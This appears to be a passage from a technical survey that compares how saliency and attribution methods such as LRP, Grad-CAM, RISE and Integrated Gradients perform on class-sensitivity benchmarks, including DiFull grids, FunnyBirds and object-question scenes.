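|---|---|---|---|
| RAP | 0.83, 0.17 | 0.17, 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 2, −1 | −1, 2 | 3 |

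RAP brings the two classes closer together in a step where LRP-α1β0 keeps them apart. The shift doesn't change the gap here because it subtracts the same amount for both classes. Such a small example isn't enough to predict what happens in a real network, since LRP-α2β1 widens the gap here but converged in the experiments.

RAP's starting point also makes the contributions to different classes more alike. Suppose two classes have independent random weights in the last layer, drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero. With many units, the contributions to the two logits have a cosine similarity of about 0. After RAP removes the signs, the similarity rises to about $2/\pi$, or 0.64. Replacing the last layer's weights with random ones should have a similar effect, so a RAP map would probably change less than a map from a method that keeps the signs.

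Nam and colleagues admit that RAP hardly distinguishes between classes, which fits this reasoning. RAP's good localisation scores on single-object photographs don't contradict it, because a map didn't have to depend on the class to score well.

### Grids with cells that cannot matter

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, tested class sensitivity by placing four photographs of different classes in a two-by-two grid. For each class, they measured how much of the map's positive attribution fell in the correct cell. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $p$, the score for cell $i$ is

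$$L_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in\text{cell }i}A^+(p)}{\sum_{p\in\text{grid}}A^+(p)}.$$

A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test used only photographs that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, and most of the reported results are for VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

However, an ordinary network can use all four cells. If the grid contains two breeds of dog, fur in one cell may raise the logit for the breed in another, and a faithful map would highlight both. Rao and colleagues therefore built a second version, DiFull, which runs each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each cell its own classifier. The other cells then cannot affect the output, so any attribution outside the correct cell is wrong. To make the test harder, they use the same class for two of the four photographs.

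Grad-CAM often highlighted both cells. Suppose a feature map on the 2×2 grid has an activation of 2 in each of those cells and 0 elsewhere, and the classifier uses only the first cell. The gradient is 1 in the first cell and 0 in the other three. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the grid, which gives 1/4, and multiplies the whole feature map by it. Both cells get 0.5, although the second has no influence. Input times gradient multiplies each activation by the gradient in the same cell, so the first cell gets 2 and the second gets 0.

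The gradient, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient scored almost perfectly on DiFull, which was guaranteed because the gradient is zero wherever the connections have been cut. On ordinary grids, when Rao and colleagues computed the maps at the pixels, the same methods spread their positive scores almost evenly over the four cells. When they computed the maps at the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM, which normally uses that layer. Part of Grad-CAM's usual advantage therefore comes from explaining only the top of the network.

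LRP did best on ordinary grids, but only with some settings. Its gamma rule multiplies positive contributions by $1+\gamma$ before dividing up the relevance. If a unit receives contributions of 4 and −3, their shares are 4 and −3 with $\gamma=0$, 2.5 and −1.5 with $\gamma=0.25$, and 1 and 0 as $\gamma$ grows without limit. At the pixel level, LRP localised poorly with $\gamma$ up to 0.01 and well with larger values, including the limit where only positive contributions receive relevance.

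Rao and colleagues used the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers, where it makes relevance mostly positive in the correct cell and negative elsewhere. They explain that a positive-only rule in the layers below preserves these signs down to the pixels, while ignoring negative contributions. A good grid score can therefore come mostly from the last layers.

This also explains how LRP can pass a test of class sensitivity despite the convergence that Sixt and colleagues found. The grid score requires only that relevance reach the correct quarter of the picture, not that the details within it depend on the class. For ResNets, the size of the grid may also help, though neither paper tests this. The grid is 448 pixels wide, twice the usual width, so relevance has to travel further before it mixes with relevance from another cell.

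Another weakness of LRP, which the grid scores don't capture, is that some of its rules give different maps for two networks that compute exactly the same function but arrange the calculation differently. Rao and colleagues show that such a rearrangement can even make LRP assign high relevance to pixels with no influence on the output.

Rao and colleagues found that blurring the finished attribution maps improved Integrated Gradients on all the networks they describe. It improved input times gradient on a VGG-19 without batch normalisation, but not on one with it. Batch normalisation centres activations around zero, and they think this scrambles the signs of the contributions. A method's rank can therefore depend on a design choice, such as batch normalisation, that has little to do with what the network recognises.

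DiFull can't show whether a map is right inside the correct cell, because a map that coloured in the whole cell would get a perfect score. Rao and colleagues therefore treat passing DiFull as a minimum requirement. DiFull also tests a network that nobody would use, so a perfect score is little evidence that a method works on a network in which every part of the image can matter.

### Synthetic birds

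*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses pictures of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The training set has 50,000 pictures and the test set 500. Because a computer draws the birds, the researchers can redraw one without its beak and measure how far the logit falls. Half the training pictures also had parts missing at random, so the network had already been trained on birds without beaks.

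One score compares the importance that a map gives each part with the drop from removing it. The score is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relationship. Another score tests class sensitivity. The researchers choose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture, and check whether each species' map gives more importance to the pair that species shares than the other species' map does. A method that produced the same map for every class would score 0.

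| Method | Part importance, VGG-16 | Class sensitivity, VGG-16 | Part importance, ResNet-50 | Class sensitivity, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Input times gradient | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

On ResNet-50, every method scored close to chance on part importance. Integrated Gradients led by 0.03, only slightly more than the 0.022 by which its score changed when Hesse and colleagues retrained the network. Class sensitivity separated the methods better. Taking absolute values lowered the class sensitivity of Integrated Gradients on both networks, which suggests that negative scores help to tell classes apart. RAP was not tested, but it discards the signs of contributions in the last layer, so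 it may lose class sensitivity for the same reason.

Hesse and colleagues tested LRP only on a vision transformer, using a version designed for such networks. This version scored 0.74 for part importance and 0.95 for class sensitivity, but these results can't show how LRP's rules would perform on VGG-16 or ResNet-50.

The known answer can also be incomplete, because removing one part at a time, like deleting single patches, can miss redundant evidence. The birds have flat colours and clearly separate parts, and the networks learned to ignore the background objects almost completely, whereas photographs contain fur, clutter and misleading context. Grad-CAM ranked first for part importance on one network but third on another trained on the same birds, so there is little reason to expect the ranking to carry over to ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues recommend testing on natural images as well.

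### Questions about objects

Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. Their network was a Relation Network, which combines convolutional layers with a part that compares pairs of positions. It receives a picture and a question, such as what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The correct map should highlight that sphere, and a different question about the same picture should produce a different map. They changed neither the network nor the pictures for the test.

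One measure scores a map by the share of its total relevance that falls on the correct object. A second uses the share of the map's top $K$ pixels that fall on the object, where $K$ is the object's size in pixels. Suppose an object covers two pixels with scores of 5 and 1, and one background pixel scores 2 while the rest score 0. The first measure gives 6/8 = 0.75 and the second gives 1/2. Neither measure requires the map to fill the object's outline.

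The test has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object, and 100,000 complex ones. For the complex questions, the "known" answer depends on assumptions. For example, to count the objects to the left of a grey cube, a network has to find the cube and the objects to its left. Arras and colleagues saw no single way to define which of them are relevant, so they made several masks for each complex question.

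The reported score for each method is the best result from several settings and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, which gives flexible methods more chances to score well. Even the simple questions test whether the map matches how the network should answer. Assuming that the network does answer that way is safer here than with photographs, but it still isn't guaranteed. A shadow or reflection outside the object could also carry information about it.

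### Where removal tests disagree

Several methods appear both in these tests and in the removal tests described earlier:

| Method | Removal tests | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | Beat the gradient with blurred patches; worse than random in ROAR at 90% removal | Barely changed when the last layer was random |
| RISE | Best of four methods on its designers' deletion and insertion tests | Poor on both ordinary and disconnected grids |
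| Input times gradient | First of eight in the ranking by Duan and colleagues; last of six by Symmetric Relevance Gain | Almost perfect on disconnected grids; almost uniform on ordinary ones |
| LRP | Ahead of the gradient-based methods by Symmetric Relevance Gain | Best on ordinary grids with suitable rules; nearly the same map for every class with a positive-only rule throughout |

RISE's results conflict partly because a deletion test uses only the ranking of the pixels, while the grid score also depends on their values. RISE's values are average probabilities, so they are all positive. Suppose it gives every pixel in the correct cell 0.5 and every other pixel 0.4. The ranking is perfect, but the grid score is only 0.5/(0.5 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.29. Subtracting 0.4 from every value would raise the grid score to 1 without changing the ranking.

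Guided Backprop is a more serious case because no rescaling can make its map respond to the last layer. It did better than the gradient in a removal test by highlighting pixels that affected the output, but it can't explain why the network predicted one class over another, because that depends on the last layer.
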